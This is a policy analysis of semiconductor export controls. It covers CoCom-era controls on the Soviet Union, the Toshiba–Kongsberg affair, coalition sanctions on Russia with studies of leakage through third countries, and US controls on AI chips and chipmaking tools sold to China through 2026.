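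The gap had not closed by the 1980s, when the CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology: Little Prospect for Catching Up* described a similar lag in microelectronics. The report predicted that the Soviet Union would fall further behind during the decade. It said progress would depend heavily on the country's own advances in microelectronics and on getting Western and Japanese hardware and software, legally or illegally. It Separately considered what would happen if Soviet industry obtained complete factories or detailed production know-how, either of which would have been worth much more than samples of finished chips.

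Soviet engineers often copied Western designs. CPU Shack's *Soviet Beauties* (2010), a collector's history of Soviet processors, describes clones of the Intel 8080 and the AMD 2901. One of the 8080 clones dates from 1991, 17 years after Intel introduced the original. This gap is weaker evidence of backwardness than it looks, because Western companies also keep making old chips for customers who need them. Soviet engineers could also do original work, as some of their versions of the American PDP-11 computer had no Western equivalent.

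The Soviet Union ran a large covert programme to acquire foreign technology. A US report filed with the *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates*, a document in the CIA's archive, describes two parts. The Military-Industrial Commission (VPK) collected designs and equipment to improve weapons and the factories that made them. Its collectors, who included the KGB and military intelligence, drew on American defence contractors, commercial databases and scientific conferences. A separate trade-diversion programme bought equipment to build up whole industries, including microelectronics.

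The CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Projected Soviet Technological Needs* says the Soviet Union had a strong technological base of its own and suggests that it used Western technology more often to speed up a project than to fill a gap. Smart weapons and signal processing were probably exceptions.

### How much of the lag came from controls?

Most of the American assessments put domestic causes first. According to *Soviet Computer Technology*, officials restricted access to computers because they feared that widespread use would weaken the state's control over information. Ministries quarrelled, and customers got poor installation, late maintenance and little chance to give feedback. Mikhail Gorbachev made microelectronics a priority for reviving the economy, and the CIA's *Advancing Soviet Technologies* (1987) examined how management practices affected that effort.

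In Freethink's *Why the USSR and China fell behind the US*, the historian Chris Miller also attributes the Soviet lag to the economics of chipmaking. American firms had a vast civilian market that paid for research, and they could draw on cheap labour in South-East Asia and expertise in Europe and Japan. Soviet firms had neither, and their strategy of copying kept them behind. According to the article, the CIA also sabotaged the copying by making sure that many of the chips reaching Soviet engineers were faulty.

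An article in Asia Times gives the controls more credit, arguing that American restrictions and prosecutions in the 1980s contributed to the failure of Russian microelectronics, and that this failure still forces Russia to use foreign chips in its weapons.

The timing is evidence against controls as the main cause of the gap. CoCom loosened its lists for years before 1979, which should have narrowed the gap if controls had been the main obstacle. But CIA analysts, judging from past performance, expected it to widen.

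Still, export controls compound the disadvantage of copying. Suppose the best American chip doubles its number of components every two years, and Soviet engineers need six years to obtain it, copy it and mass-produce the copy. Six years is three doublings, so their best chip will always have an eighth as many components as the American one. If export controls add two years, the fraction falls to a sixteenth. The controls account for only two of the eight years of delay, but they halve the number of components on the best Soviet chip.

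None of these assessments estimates how much of the Soviet lag was due to CoCom. The most reasonable reading is that the Soviet Union would have been well behind anyway, and that CoCom made copying the West somewhat more expensive and caused it to happen somewhat later. That would count as success for a coalition that wanted delay, but it is poor evidence that controls alone can hold back a country with a healthy chip industry.

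### The Toshiba–Kongsberg sale

CoCom's best-known failure involved machine tools. The Soviet navy needed propellers with very smooth, precisely shaped surfaces to make its submarines quieter, and only a few companies made machines that could cut such propellers.

Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise* summarises Toshiba's own investigation. In the mid-1970s Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company, refused a Soviet order for advanced milling machines, and a French rival, Ratier-Forest, apparently filled it. This backfilling made Toshiba Machine willing to act dishonestly. When Soviet officials hinted at another order in 1979 and 1980, the company's president told the export manager to do whatever was necessary to get the business.

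Tekmashimport, a Soviet trading organisation with links to the KGB, arranged the purchase of propeller-milling machines from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg Case*. The contract was worth $17 million. Kongsberg supplied the computer controls. The Christian Science Monitor reported that the two companies presented the four large machines to the Japanese authorities as less advanced models. The companies delivered the equipment in 1983 and 1984, and the sale became public only in 1987.

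The effect of Toshiba's sale on Soviet submarines is disputed. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba* reports the company's claim that its workers had seen similar French machines in the Soviet Union, so a French firm may have sold the technology first. US government sources replied that Soviet submarines became "silent" only after Toshiba's sale, which they put at eight machines. Both accounts can be true if the French machines were less capable or the Soviet navy needed years to use them well.

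A Norwegian police inquiry showed that Toshiba Machine's sale was a small part of the leak. Over ten years, French, British, Italian and West German firms had sold the Soviet Union 140 sophisticated milling machines with Kongsberg controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*. Many of the machines went to military sites.

Members of Congress wanted to ban Toshiba's products from the United States for two to five years. Japan's trade minister, Hajime Tamura, made an emergency trip to Washington and described the atmosphere there as "extremely severe" (Los Angeles Times, 1987). The Reagan administration opposed mandatory penalties. In a statement of 18 September, officials said the real problem was the weak control systems of allied governments (Reagan Library, 1987). In a paper held in the CIA's archive, the administration warned that punishment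 would invite retaliation and make allies less willing to cooperate.

Congress passed a narrower penalty in 1988. It barred imports from Toshiba Machine for three years and kept the parent company out of federal contracts for the same period.

Japan amended its export law so that the trade ministry would consult the foreign ministry on cases involving national security. But The Christian Science Monitor found that in practice the trade ministry decided which cases to pass on, and that it consulted the defence agency only a few times a month.

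The Toshiba-Kongsberg affair is directly relevant to the MATCH bill. Bown (2023) points out that American export law didn't reach Toshiba and Kongsberg because they designed and made their leading products outside the United States. Washington could only threaten their access to the American market after they had sold to the Soviet Union. The foreign direct product rule is partly meant to prevent that from happening again. The threat of penalties led to reforms, but the Reagan administration's warning about allied resentment resembles what the Dutch government says now.

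### Why CoCom ended

CoCom lost its purpose before its members dissolved it. After communist governments fell in eastern Europe, the members met in Paris in 1990 to reconsider the controls, and President George H. W. Bush proposed removing many of them. In 1992 the members opened cooperation to the countries of the former Soviet Union, which they now wanted as trading partners. They dissolved the committee on 31 March 1994 but kept many of the restrictions in national law until the Wassenaar Arrangement began two years later.

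An agreement that names its target can be strict, but it needs a new justification when relations with that target improve. CoCom's members had also never agreed on a purpose for the controls beyond countering the Soviet threat, so they did not keep their veto over one another's sales when Wassenaar replaced CoCom.

### The coalition against Russia

The coalition against Russia formed quickly in 2022. Global Affairs Canada's *High priority items list subject to export controls* (2023) describes a Global Export Control Coalition of 39 members that imposed "substantially similar" controls on Russia and Belarus. Each government wrote its own law, and no committee like CoCom ruled on exceptions.

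Ukrainian investigators took foreign parts out of captured and destroyed weapons, which helped governments see what Russia most needed. The United States, the EU, Japan and Britain then drew up a common list. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Common High Priority Items List (CHPL)* (2024) lists 50 types of goods by the six-digit customs codes that almost all countries use, so a customs officer in Turkey or Kazakhstan can recognise a listed product without knowing American law.

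Integrated circuits are in the list's top tier because precision weapons depend on them, Russia makes few of its own, and few companies worldwide can supply them. Lower tiers cover radio and navigation equipment, simpler electronic parts, bearings and optics, equipment for making and testing electronics, and computer-controlled machine tools.

A six-digit trade code is broad, however. The code for processors covers chips for washing machines as well as chips for missiles, so studies based on these codes can measure how much Russia bought, but only roughly how useful it was.

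### How much still arrived?

The coalition's early results were discouraging. The International Working Group on Russian Sanctions (2024), an expert group that worked with the KSE Institute in Kyiv, found that Russia imported $8.77 billion of priority battlefield goods between January and October 2023, only 10% less than before the sanctions. Re: Russia (2024) reports that semiconductors made up $2.06 billion of this total, and that 41% of the goods were produced in China, about 26% in the United States and 7% in Taiwan. In a peer-reviewed article, Hilgenstock, Ribakova and colleagues (2024) similarly found that imports had surged since mid-2022 and were close to their level before the invasion.

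Comparing imports with an earlier year can mislead, because a country at war wants far more of these goods than it did in peacetime. Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025) tried to allow for this in *Trade Sanctions* by using Russian customs records up to December 2023 to compare each sanctioned product with similar ones that remained legal. Imports of sanctioned products from the countries that had banned them fell by 55% on average, and by 72% by the end of the period. Imports of the same products from friendlier countries, such as China and Turkey, rose by nearly 150%. Other routes made up about half of the loss, leaving total imports of sanctioned products 27% lower than they would otherwise have been.

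From company accounts, they found that Russian firms that had relied on the banned imports before the war lost 14% of their revenue relative to comparable firms, and those in science and technology lost about 20%. Competitors did not make up the difference. The exposed firms also won 31% less in government contracts by value. The study covers all sanctioned goods, so its findings apply more to Russian industry in general than to missiles.

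Results for priority goods alone are more mixed. In *Working Around Sanctions*, a study for the French research institute CEPII, Emlinger and Lefebvre (2025) compared Russia's imports in 2021 and 2023. They found that suppliers in countries without sanctions had fully replaced the lost imports for 37% of sanctioned products and 73% of strategic ones. These percentages give a minor part the same weight as a processor, so most products can recover while total supplies of the most important ones stay low.

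In *EU's Export Embargoes on Russia*, Ito (2026) used United Nations trade data for 2019 to 2024 and found that the embargo cut EU exports of high-priority goods to Russia by 93%. Across all the goods the EU sanctioned, exports from countries friendlier to Russia offset about half of the EU's reduction in 2022 and almost all of it in 2023.

The newest figures, from July 2026, look better for the coalition. Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026), in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, found that Russia's total imports of high-priority goods had stayed below half their pre-war value for an extended period. China's share rose from 25–30% before the war to about 75%, while direct sales from coalition countries almost disappeared. Only imports of computer-controlled machine tools rose above their earlier level.

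| Study | Period | Data | Main figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Working Group on Russian Sanctions | January–October 2023 | Trade records for battlefield goods | Imports 10% below pre-sanctions level |
| Emlinger and Lefebvre | 2021 against 2023 | International trade statistics | 73% of strategic products fully replaced |
| Egorov and colleagues | To December 2023 | Russian customs records and company accounts | Sanctioned imports down 27% overall |
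| Ito | 2019–2024 | United Nations trade data | EU sales of priority goods down 93% |
| Risinger and Hilgenstock | To late 2025 | Trading partners' reported exports | Priority imports down by more than half |

Differences in the data explain part of the gap between the 10% figure and the fall of more than half. Russia stopped publishing detailed trade figures in 2022, and the unofficial customs records that researchers had used became incomplete after 2023. The newer study relies on what other countries report selling. The first edition of *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026) warned that such reports almost certainly undercount the trade, because sellers have reason to hide it and the United Arab Emirates reports no product-level data. The true fall is therefore probably smaller than the latest figure.

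Part of it may be a real improvement, because enforcement got stricter after the early studies ended. In *The Effectiveness of EU Export Bans on Military Goods*, Scheckenhofer, Teti and colleagues (2026) calculate that in 2022 and 2023 the EU's bans had raised the cost of trade by only 19%, far less than a working ban would. Stricter enforcement and pressure on intermediary countries in early 2024 then cut exports to 8% of their pre-war level. Their figures cover EU goods, while the Kyiv researchers also count what China sells.

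### The routes through third countries

Some of the goods that reached Russia from China or Turkey were local substitutes, and others were Western products that middlemen had resold. A coalition can act against the resale of its own products but has little power over the local substitutes.

Russian customs records list both where a shipment came from and where the product was made. Egorov and colleagues used them to show that resale explains almost all of the increase in imports from friendlier countries, and that about two-thirds of the increase consisted of goods made in countries that had banned their export to Russia. Ito found only limited evidence of resale. His data lacked the country of origin, so he looked for products that a transit country both bought from the EU and sold to Russia. Because that method would miss an American chip shipped from a factory in Asia to Hong Kong and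 then to Russia, the customs records are better evidence, at least up to 2023.

Parts recovered from the battlefield support the same conclusion. According to bne IntelliNews' *Russian technology imports at pre-war levels, tougher export controls needed*, a study for the think tank Bruegel found that companies from coalition countries had produced 95% of the foreign components identified in Russian weapons, and American companies alone 72%. The researchers suggested that Russia may be unable to replace Western parts with Chinese ones, or may not have needed to try.

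Scheckenhofer, Teti and Wanner (2025), in *Dodging Trade Sanctions*, found that after the war began, countries friendly to Russia became 20 percentage points more likely than neutral ones to export military goods there. Of the EU military goods that still reach Russia indirectly, 36% go through Turkey, 23% through China, 16% through Hong Kong and 10% through the Emirates, according to osna.fm's *EU Military Goods Still Reach Russia via Third Countries, Study Finds*. Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2024), in *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions*, traced goods that exporters sent across Russia to neighbouring countries but that never arrived. They also found signs that traders had labelled banned goods as similar legal ones.

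Chips were harder to replace than most other goods. Before the war, Russia got most of its top-tier items from the Netherlands. Purchases jumped from about $20 million a month to $63 million in December 2021, apparently to build a stockpile. Hong Kong later became the main source, but Risinger and colleagues found that its sales hardly made up for the loss of Dutch sales alone.

Threats against middlemen can work quickly. In December 2023 the United States authorised penalties against foreign banks that financed Russia's military suppliers, but Indian sales of simpler electronic parts to Russia still grew from at most $10 million a month in 2023 to $137 million in August 2024. A senior US Treasury official had reportedly warned India's banks in July, and by September sales had fallen to $7 million. *The Limited Effectiveness of Sanctions on Russia* (Funke and Wende, 2025) also finds, using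 a model of the trade, that penalties against specific foreign intermediaries substantially reduce Russia's imports of critical technology. China is a harder case, because its banks and manufacturers supply most of what Russia buys and Washington has more to lose by punishing them.

### What Russia pays

Sanctioned goods that still reach Russia can cost much more. *From sanctions to price surges* (Korhonen and Simola, 2025) found that their unit prices rose, often drastically, even for goods from countries that had not imposed sanctions. According to a Bank of Finland study reported in The Moscow Times' *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia*, prices of controlled Chinese goods rose by 87% for Russian buyers and 9% for others between 2021 and 2024. Turkish sellers charged Russians 25% to 55% more than they charged other customers.

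Spending can rise even during a shortage. Russia spent 76% more on Chinese ball bearings but received 13% fewer of them, so the average price roughly doubled (1.76/0.87 ≈ 2.02).

Emlinger and Lefebvre estimate that prices for strategic products rose by 122%. Freight and insurance explain part of the increase, but Emlinger and Lefebvre attribute most of the general rise in import prices to sellers who took larger profits once Western competitors had left. Many of the new suppliers were cheaper ones, which suggests that Russia was also getting lower quality.

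Risinger and Hilgenstock report that in 2025 Russia paid China about 300% more than China's other customers did, but that for most of the war it paid less than 50% above world prices for priority goods as a whole. Both figures can be correct because they use different baselines. For example, if China sells a part to most customers for $10, the world average is $30, and Russia pays $40, then Russia pays 300% more than China's other customers but only 33% more than the world price. The 300% figure probably also includes differences in quality, since Russia already paid China a premium in 2021.

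Higher chip prices drain Russia's budget but do less to limit its weapons production. A price rise matters little when the part is a small share of the total cost, as with spare parts for a fab. If chips account for 2% of a missile's cost, quadrupling their price would add only 6% to the cost of the missile. The lost output that Egorov and colleagues found among Russian firms is stronger evidence of damage than the higher prices.

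### Which of these conditions hold for AI chips and chipmaking tools?

Many parts in Russian weapons are ordinary commercial chips. Distributors sell them in huge numbers, a box of them can supply many missiles, and nobody records where each one goes. AI chips are easier to track, because a buyer needs thousands in one place to train a leading model. But an eight-chip server is small enough to resell through a shell company, as the smuggling cases show. A coalition should expect some AI chips to get past its controls, though fewer than the ordinary chips that get past the controls on Russia.

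Lithography machines look more like the milling machines of the 1980s. They are large and come from few suppliers, so officials can examine each sale. Each failure also does more harm, because a lithography machine in the wrong fab can help make chips for years, while a smuggled AI chip adds only one chip to China's stock. The Norwegian inquiry shows that several companies in allied countries can break the rules for a decade before anyone notices, although ASML's machines are harder to hide because they need constant servicing.

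Russia's purchases of computer-controlled tools show that machines are not always controllable. Coalition countries were the leading makers, but Chinese firms could supply alternatives, and Russia bought more than before, at about four times the price other customers paid. Control depends on whether a capable supplier remains outside the coalition. Russia has such a supplier in China, whereas China has none for advanced lithography, though it can increasingly buy etching and deposition tools from its own firms.

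As a target, China differs from the Soviet Union most in its domestic economy. Miller argues that Soviet chipmakers fell behind because they lacked a civilian market and links to suppliers abroad. Chinese chipmakers have a vast home market and decades of experience in global supply chains, so a coalition can't rely mainly on domestic failures to hold them back.

Controls on China also cost the coalition far more than controls on Russia. Before the war, Russia bought an almost negligible share of the coalition's exports of priority goods, according to Risinger and colleagues, while China is one of the largest buyers of the same goods. Governments lost little by giving up the Russian market, and they had just watched Russia invade a neighbour. Companies in CoCom countries sold the Soviet Union 140 milling machines even though their governments believed they faced a military threat. Dutch and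 Japanese toolmakers have much larger sales to protect in China, and their governments are less certain that the danger justifies the loss.

The Indian episode is more encouraging for controls on AI chips. Singapore, Malaysia and the Gulf states depend on American chips for their own data centres, so a threat to their supply could make them act against resellers, much as the threat to Indian banks did. The threat would have less effect on a reseller in Hong Kong, which is part of China and already faces the same limits on advanced chips as the rest of the country.

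## What have the controls on China achieved so far?

Chinese companies still can't buy the best AI chips or lithography machines, and their own versions are well behind. But China now makes usable AI chips, and its leading models have trailed the American ones by months. It is hard to say how much of the remaining gap the controls caused, because the United States changed them repeatedly and China was funding its own chip industry long before they began.

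### From named companies to a whole country

The earliest restrictions covered individual firms. McGuire begins with Fujian Jinhua, a memory-chip maker that nearly went out of business after the United States put it on the Entity List in 2018. The United States added Huawei in May 2019 and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, in December 2020. Huawei's revenue fell by 29% in 2021, after it lost its supply of processors from TSMC and sold its Honor phone business. By 2024 it had recovered most of the loss.

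In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, replaced the older aim of staying a couple of generations ahead of China with that of keeping "as large of a lead as possible". A month later the US imposed controls on AI chips and chipmaking tools that applied to all of China.

The 2022 limit on AI chips applied only to chips that were fast at both processing data and exchanging it with other chips. Nvidia slowed the data links on its H100, left its processing power unchanged, and sold it in China as the H800. In October 2023 the United States replaced the limit with one based mainly on processing power, and Nvidia designed the much weaker H20. The table tracks the fastest Nvidia data-centre chip legally on sale in China by total processing performance (TPP), the measure used in the old AI Diffusion Framework.

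| From | US policy | Fastest Nvidia chip on legal sale | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before autumn 2022 | No general limit | A100 | 4,992 |
| October 2022 | Limit on chips with fast processing and fast links | H800 | 15,832 |
| October 2023 | Limit based mainly on processing power | H20 | 2,368 |
| April 2025 | Licence needed for the H20 | Nothing of the H20's class | – |
| August 2025 | H20 licences in return for 15% of the revenue | H20 | 2,368 |
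| January 2026 | H200 licences case by case | H200 | 15,832 |

The H200 licences let Chinese buyers purchase chips with about the same processing power as the H800, which they could buy in early 2023, but with more memory. By then, buyers elsewhere had moved on to the B200, which has a TPP of 36,000.

In December 2024, Washington added limits on high-bandwidth memory and on more Chinese companies. ChinaTalk reported in 2026 that Washington had not substantively updated its chip and tool controls since. The next large change was the November 2026 rule on remote access.

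### The H20 and H200 reversals

In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a licence to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China, which left Nvidia with a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use. In July the administration said it would grant licences. By then Chinese officials had begun to discourage companies from buying the chip, and few sales followed.

The H200 followed a similar course on a larger scale. President Trump announced the sales after a summit with Xi Jinping, and officials began to review applications individually in January 2026. Nvidia had to bring the chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, into the United States before sending them to China. This let the government collect its 25% as an import tariff, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

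American officials approved far more chips than China accepted. In November the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee used a power in export control law to publish licensing data, which the committee summarised in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and the Bureau of Industry and Security had approved more than 879,000, or about a quarter. Buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon designates as Chinese military companies. The committee said that some of Nvidia's applications relied on possible fronts for chip smuggling. The approvals were about six times the median estimate of chips smuggled into China in 2024.

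Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, told Congress that there had been only "minimal exports" by mid-July (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). Beijing let in the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, in August. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the United States allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. With ten approved companies, the maximum would be a million chips, which fits the committee's total.

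Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported in November that several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, a tenth of that allowance. About 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so those chips should already have cleared the US controls.

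Nvidia's accounts are hard to reconcile with the reported 600,000 chips in storage. The company sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At an illustrative price of $30,000 each, that is 80,000 chips, while 600,000 would cost $18 billion. Nvidia may not have recorded most of the stored chips as sales, or the reported number may be too high.

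On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping the licensed chips. Kress did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia also left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its next forecast, according to *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026). Jensen Huang, the main advocate of selling to China, had resigned days earlier but was chief executive again by early December.

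In Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), the Georgetown researcher Jacob Feldgoise plausibly attributes Beijing's reluctance to a preference for creating demand for Chinese chips over relying on better ones from Nvidia. Letting each company buy 10,000 Nvidia chips gives the leading developers some help while leaving most of the market to Huawei and other domestic suppliers. That undermines Huang's argument that sales would keep China dependent, since the Chinese government can stop its companies from becoming dependent.

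### The AI Overwatch bill

The H200 decision led members of Congress to seek a say over such sales. Lawfare describes an earlier attempt, the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before selling to China. The Senate passed it, but lawmakers dropped it from the final defence bill after the White House and Nvidia lobbied against it.

The *AI OVERWATCH Act*, a bill in the US Congress, would add a licence requirement for advanced AI chips to the Export Control Reform Act, the main US law on dual-use exports. Under one of the two tiers in the January 2026 version, Congress would review sales of chips such as the H200 and AMD's MI325X to countries of concern, as it does foreign arms sales. The government notifies Congress of an arms sale, and Congress can pass a resolution against it, but the president can veto the resolution. Congress has never stopped an arms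 sale this way, so the review might publicise H200 sales more often than it blocks them.

The January text would bar sales of Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell chips to China for at least two years, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026). The executive branch already blocked those sales, so the ban would mainly stop the president from allowing them.

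The later text shortens the ban to at least 18 months. On 9 December 2026 the bill was in the House's final version of the annual defence bill, along with the MATCH and Chip Security Acts, and Congress was on track to pass all three within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Neither chamber had yet held its final vote. If the bill becomes law at the end of December, the ban will last until at least around the end of June 2028. Chinese buyers would still be waiting for Blackwell more than four years after Nvidia announced it in March 2024.

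### China's chips and memory

Teardowns provide the best evidence of the quality of Chinese chips. In September 2023 the Canadian firm TechInsights opened a new Huawei phone and found a processor that SMIC had made with a 7-nanometre process, using DUV machines and multi-patterning. That was two generations beyond the limit the 2022 controls were meant to impose on China. In December 2025 TechInsights found that another Huawei phone contained a chip made with a denser SMIC process, though it fell short of the 5-nanometre processes that TSMC and Samsung had introduced in 2020. This is consistent with McGuire's testimony that China could not make chips at 5 nanometres or better without EUV.

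Taking a phone apart shows what kind of chip a factory can make, but not what share of its chips work or how many it produces. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. This official estimate had no published method and came from an administration defending its controls.

Huawei also had a large supply from abroad. Gregory Allen of CSIS reported in March 2025, citing conversations with government officials, that TSMC had made more than two million processor dies for Huawei's Ascend AI chips, apparently after intermediaries hid who the customer was. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses two dies, so two million dies could make a million chips if none were faulty. That is five years of production at the rate Kessler gave. Counts of Ascend chips sold therefore overstate what Chinese fabs could make.

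The United States responded in January 2025 with a rule requiring foundries to presume that an advanced processor is a controlled AI chip unless they show otherwise. Morrison Foerster explains that the November 2026 rule gives foundries fewer ways to overcome that presumption when the chip's designer is not approved.

According to James, Chinese chips dominated their home market by August 2026. Their market share is weak evidence of quality, because the US and Chinese governments were both keeping the main competitor out. When chips are scarce, domestic suppliers can win nearly all of such a market even if customers would prefer something else.

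High-bandwidth memory may limit China's output of AI chips more than processors do. In September 2025, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis called it the bottleneck for Huawei. Using estimates of factory capacity, the firm forecast that the Chinese memory maker CXMT would produce about two million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 of Huawei's 910C chips, which need eight stacks each. Also in September 2025, Huawei announced that it had developed its own high-bandwidth memory for its next AI chips.

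Chinese companies had months to buy high-bandwidth memory before the United States restricted it in December 2024. Reuters reported in August 2024 that Huawei and Baidu were stockpiling Samsung's chips, and that China had provided about 30% of Samsung's revenue from this type of memory in the first half of the year. Until the stockpile runs out, Huawei's output shows little about whether China can replace the foreign supply.

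### Tools bought and tools made

China bought more chipmaking equipment after the 2022 controls than before them. The industry association SEMI, which collects sales figures from toolmakers, recorded $28.3 billion of sales to China in 2022, $36.6 billion in 2023 and $49.6 billion in 2024. China's share of the world market rose from 26% to 42% over those years. Some of the buying was stockpiling, including the 90 immersion DUV machines that Chinese fabs bought from ASML in 2024. Much of the equipment was for making older kinds of chip, which the controls mostly allowed.

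Chinese toolmakers also grew. According to McGuire, their share of the Chinese market more than doubled between 2020 and 2023, to 14%, and they had 3.2% of the world market in 2023. But foreign toolmakers' sales in China grew by far more. SEMI put the Chinese market at $18.7 billion in 2020. If foreign firms had about 93% of it then and 86% of the larger market in 2023, their sales rose from roughly $17 billion to $31 billion. Through 2023, at least, Chinese tools mostly met new demand rather than displacing American and allied ones.

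The 14% is an average across very different tools, and Chinese firms are much closer to the frontier in etching and deposition than in lithography. McGuire concludes that the controls have slowed China's advanced chipmaking, but that allied tools and servicing have helped its best fabs, particularly SMIC South, expand and get more usable chips from each wafer. SMIC South has China's largest 7-nanometre production line and can no longer buy American equipment.

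### Compute and models

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) collected public records of 500 large AI computing clusters. In March 2025 the United States had about 75% of the computing performance in the data and China 15%. The data covered only an estimated 10–20% of the world total, and Chinese owners have had good reason not to disclose their clusters since the controls began, so the true Chinese share could be higher.

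A count by location also misses chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. According to Technopolis News, the investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November 2026 rule on remote access could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year. Direct H200 sales to China were running at an annual rate of less than $10 billion in Nvidia's last reported quarter. If the forecast is roughly right, Chinese companies were getting several times as much American compute through foreign data centres as through licensed imports.

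The gap between Chinese and American models has been much smaller than the gap in compute. Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into a single capability index. In January 2026 it calculated that the best Chinese model had trailed the best American one by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Such an index depends on which tests it includes, and developers can tune models for well-known tests.

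How to interpret that result depends on which chips the Chinese models were trained on. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s for about 57 days, or 2.79 million chip-hours. The H800 complied with the first version of the rules, so V3 is evidence of what a developer could do through a loophole that Washington has since closed. Technopolis News writes that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips, but does not explain what the signs are. Dan Fisher-Owens, an export lawyer, told the outlet that the training may have taken place in data centres outside China. If so, the models are weak evidence of how well Chinese developers could do with Chinese chips.

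### What studies of companies have found

*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, measured the cost to American suppliers. It used data on who sells to whom to compare US companies whose Chinese customers had just come under US export controls with similar companies that had no such customers. The affected suppliers' share prices fell by about 2.5% more than market movements would predict, a combined loss of $130 billion. Their profits, bank borrowing and employment also fell.

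The suppliers also became more likely to drop Chinese customers that faced no controls, perhaps because they feared those companies would be restricted next. The researchers found no sign that the suppliers replaced the lost customers with new ones at home or in friendly countries. Because the study covers many industries, the $130 billion is not the cost of the chip controls alone. The figure is also based on a fall in share prices, which reflects investors' forecasts, and those may have been wrong.

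Predictions that the controls would leave American firms short of research money would have been badly wrong for Nvidia, the leading AI chip designer. Its research spending rose from $7.3 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2023 to $12.9 billion two years later, as demand for AI chips outside China grew rapidly. This doesn't prove that the controls did it no harm, since it might have grown even faster with the Chinese market. The warning may hold better for makers of chipmaking tools, which depend more on China and have fewer other customers.

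*Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling* (Han, Jiang and Mei, 2024) used patents from both countries to measure how far each relied on the other's inventions. In fields where the two drew apart, Chinese firms filed more patents but had lower productivity and market value. They were apparently working harder to develop technology they could previously have bought. The separation the study measures is general and has causes besides export controls, and most of its data predate October 2022. Its result fits what Clayton and colleagues found in company records.

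Patent counts can also mislead, because Chinese local governments have long paid companies to file patents. Data on yields, costs and repeat orders would better show whether substitution has worked, but Chinese chipmakers on the Entity List have little reason to publish any.

### The missing comparison

Each of these outcomes has to be compared with what would have happened without controls, and no other country is similar enough to China to serve as a comparison. Beijing set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan. It raised 204 billion for a second round in 2019, 47% more than the first, and 344 billion (about $47 billion at the time) for a third in 2024, 69% more than the second. The controls may have accelerated the spending, but three rising figures aren't enough to show that.

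The dies from TSMC, the smuggled chips and the rented compute all reached Chinese companies despite a policy of denying them advanced AI chips. These leaks count against the policy as governments have run it, but they are poor evidence of what well-enforced controls would do. This distinction matters to a coalition deciding whether to spend more on enforcement.

Frequent rule changes also make the controls' effects hard to measure. A company that bought H800s in 2023 could use them for years, so a model released in 2025 may reflect the rules of two years earlier. Each announcement also gave buyers a reason to stockpile before the next, which raised imports at first and lowered them later. Comparing imports year on year will therefore make stockpiling look like a failure of the controls and the later drop look like a success.

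Model quality is the least direct measure because it depends on methods as well as compute, so a short lag does not prove that the controls failed. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of *a* each year, a developer with 1/*g* of the leader's compute trails by ln *g* / ln *a* years. Rhodium Group expects a sixfold American lead in compute in 2027 if current sales and leaks continue. With *g* = 6 and Barnett's range of 3 to 60 for *a*, the lag would be 5 to 20 months.

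Epoch AI's average of seven months lies inside that range, so a large compute gap might produce a lag of that length even if the controls are effective. Distillation could shorten the lag further. The controls also don't account for the whole compute gap, because American technology companies have spent far more on data centres than Chinese ones and would probably have led anyway.

### Tight controls or a faster rival?

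Supporters of the policy argue that controls worked where governments applied them early and completely. The closest test compares technologies within China, because they all had the same government and similar funding. The Dutch have never let an EUV machine into China, and Chinese fabs have not reached true 5-nanometre production. Allied governments still let some DUV machines into China and allow their companies to service them, and Chinese fabs use DUV machines to make 7-nanometre chips. High-bandwidth memory was freely available until December 2024, and Huawei stockpiled it.

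The comparison is flawed because EUV machines are both the most tightly controlled and by far the hardest to copy. China might not have built its own even if the Dutch had sold it some, but it would have the chips those machines can make. The controls therefore deserve more credit for delaying China's advanced chips than for the absence of a Chinese EUV machine.

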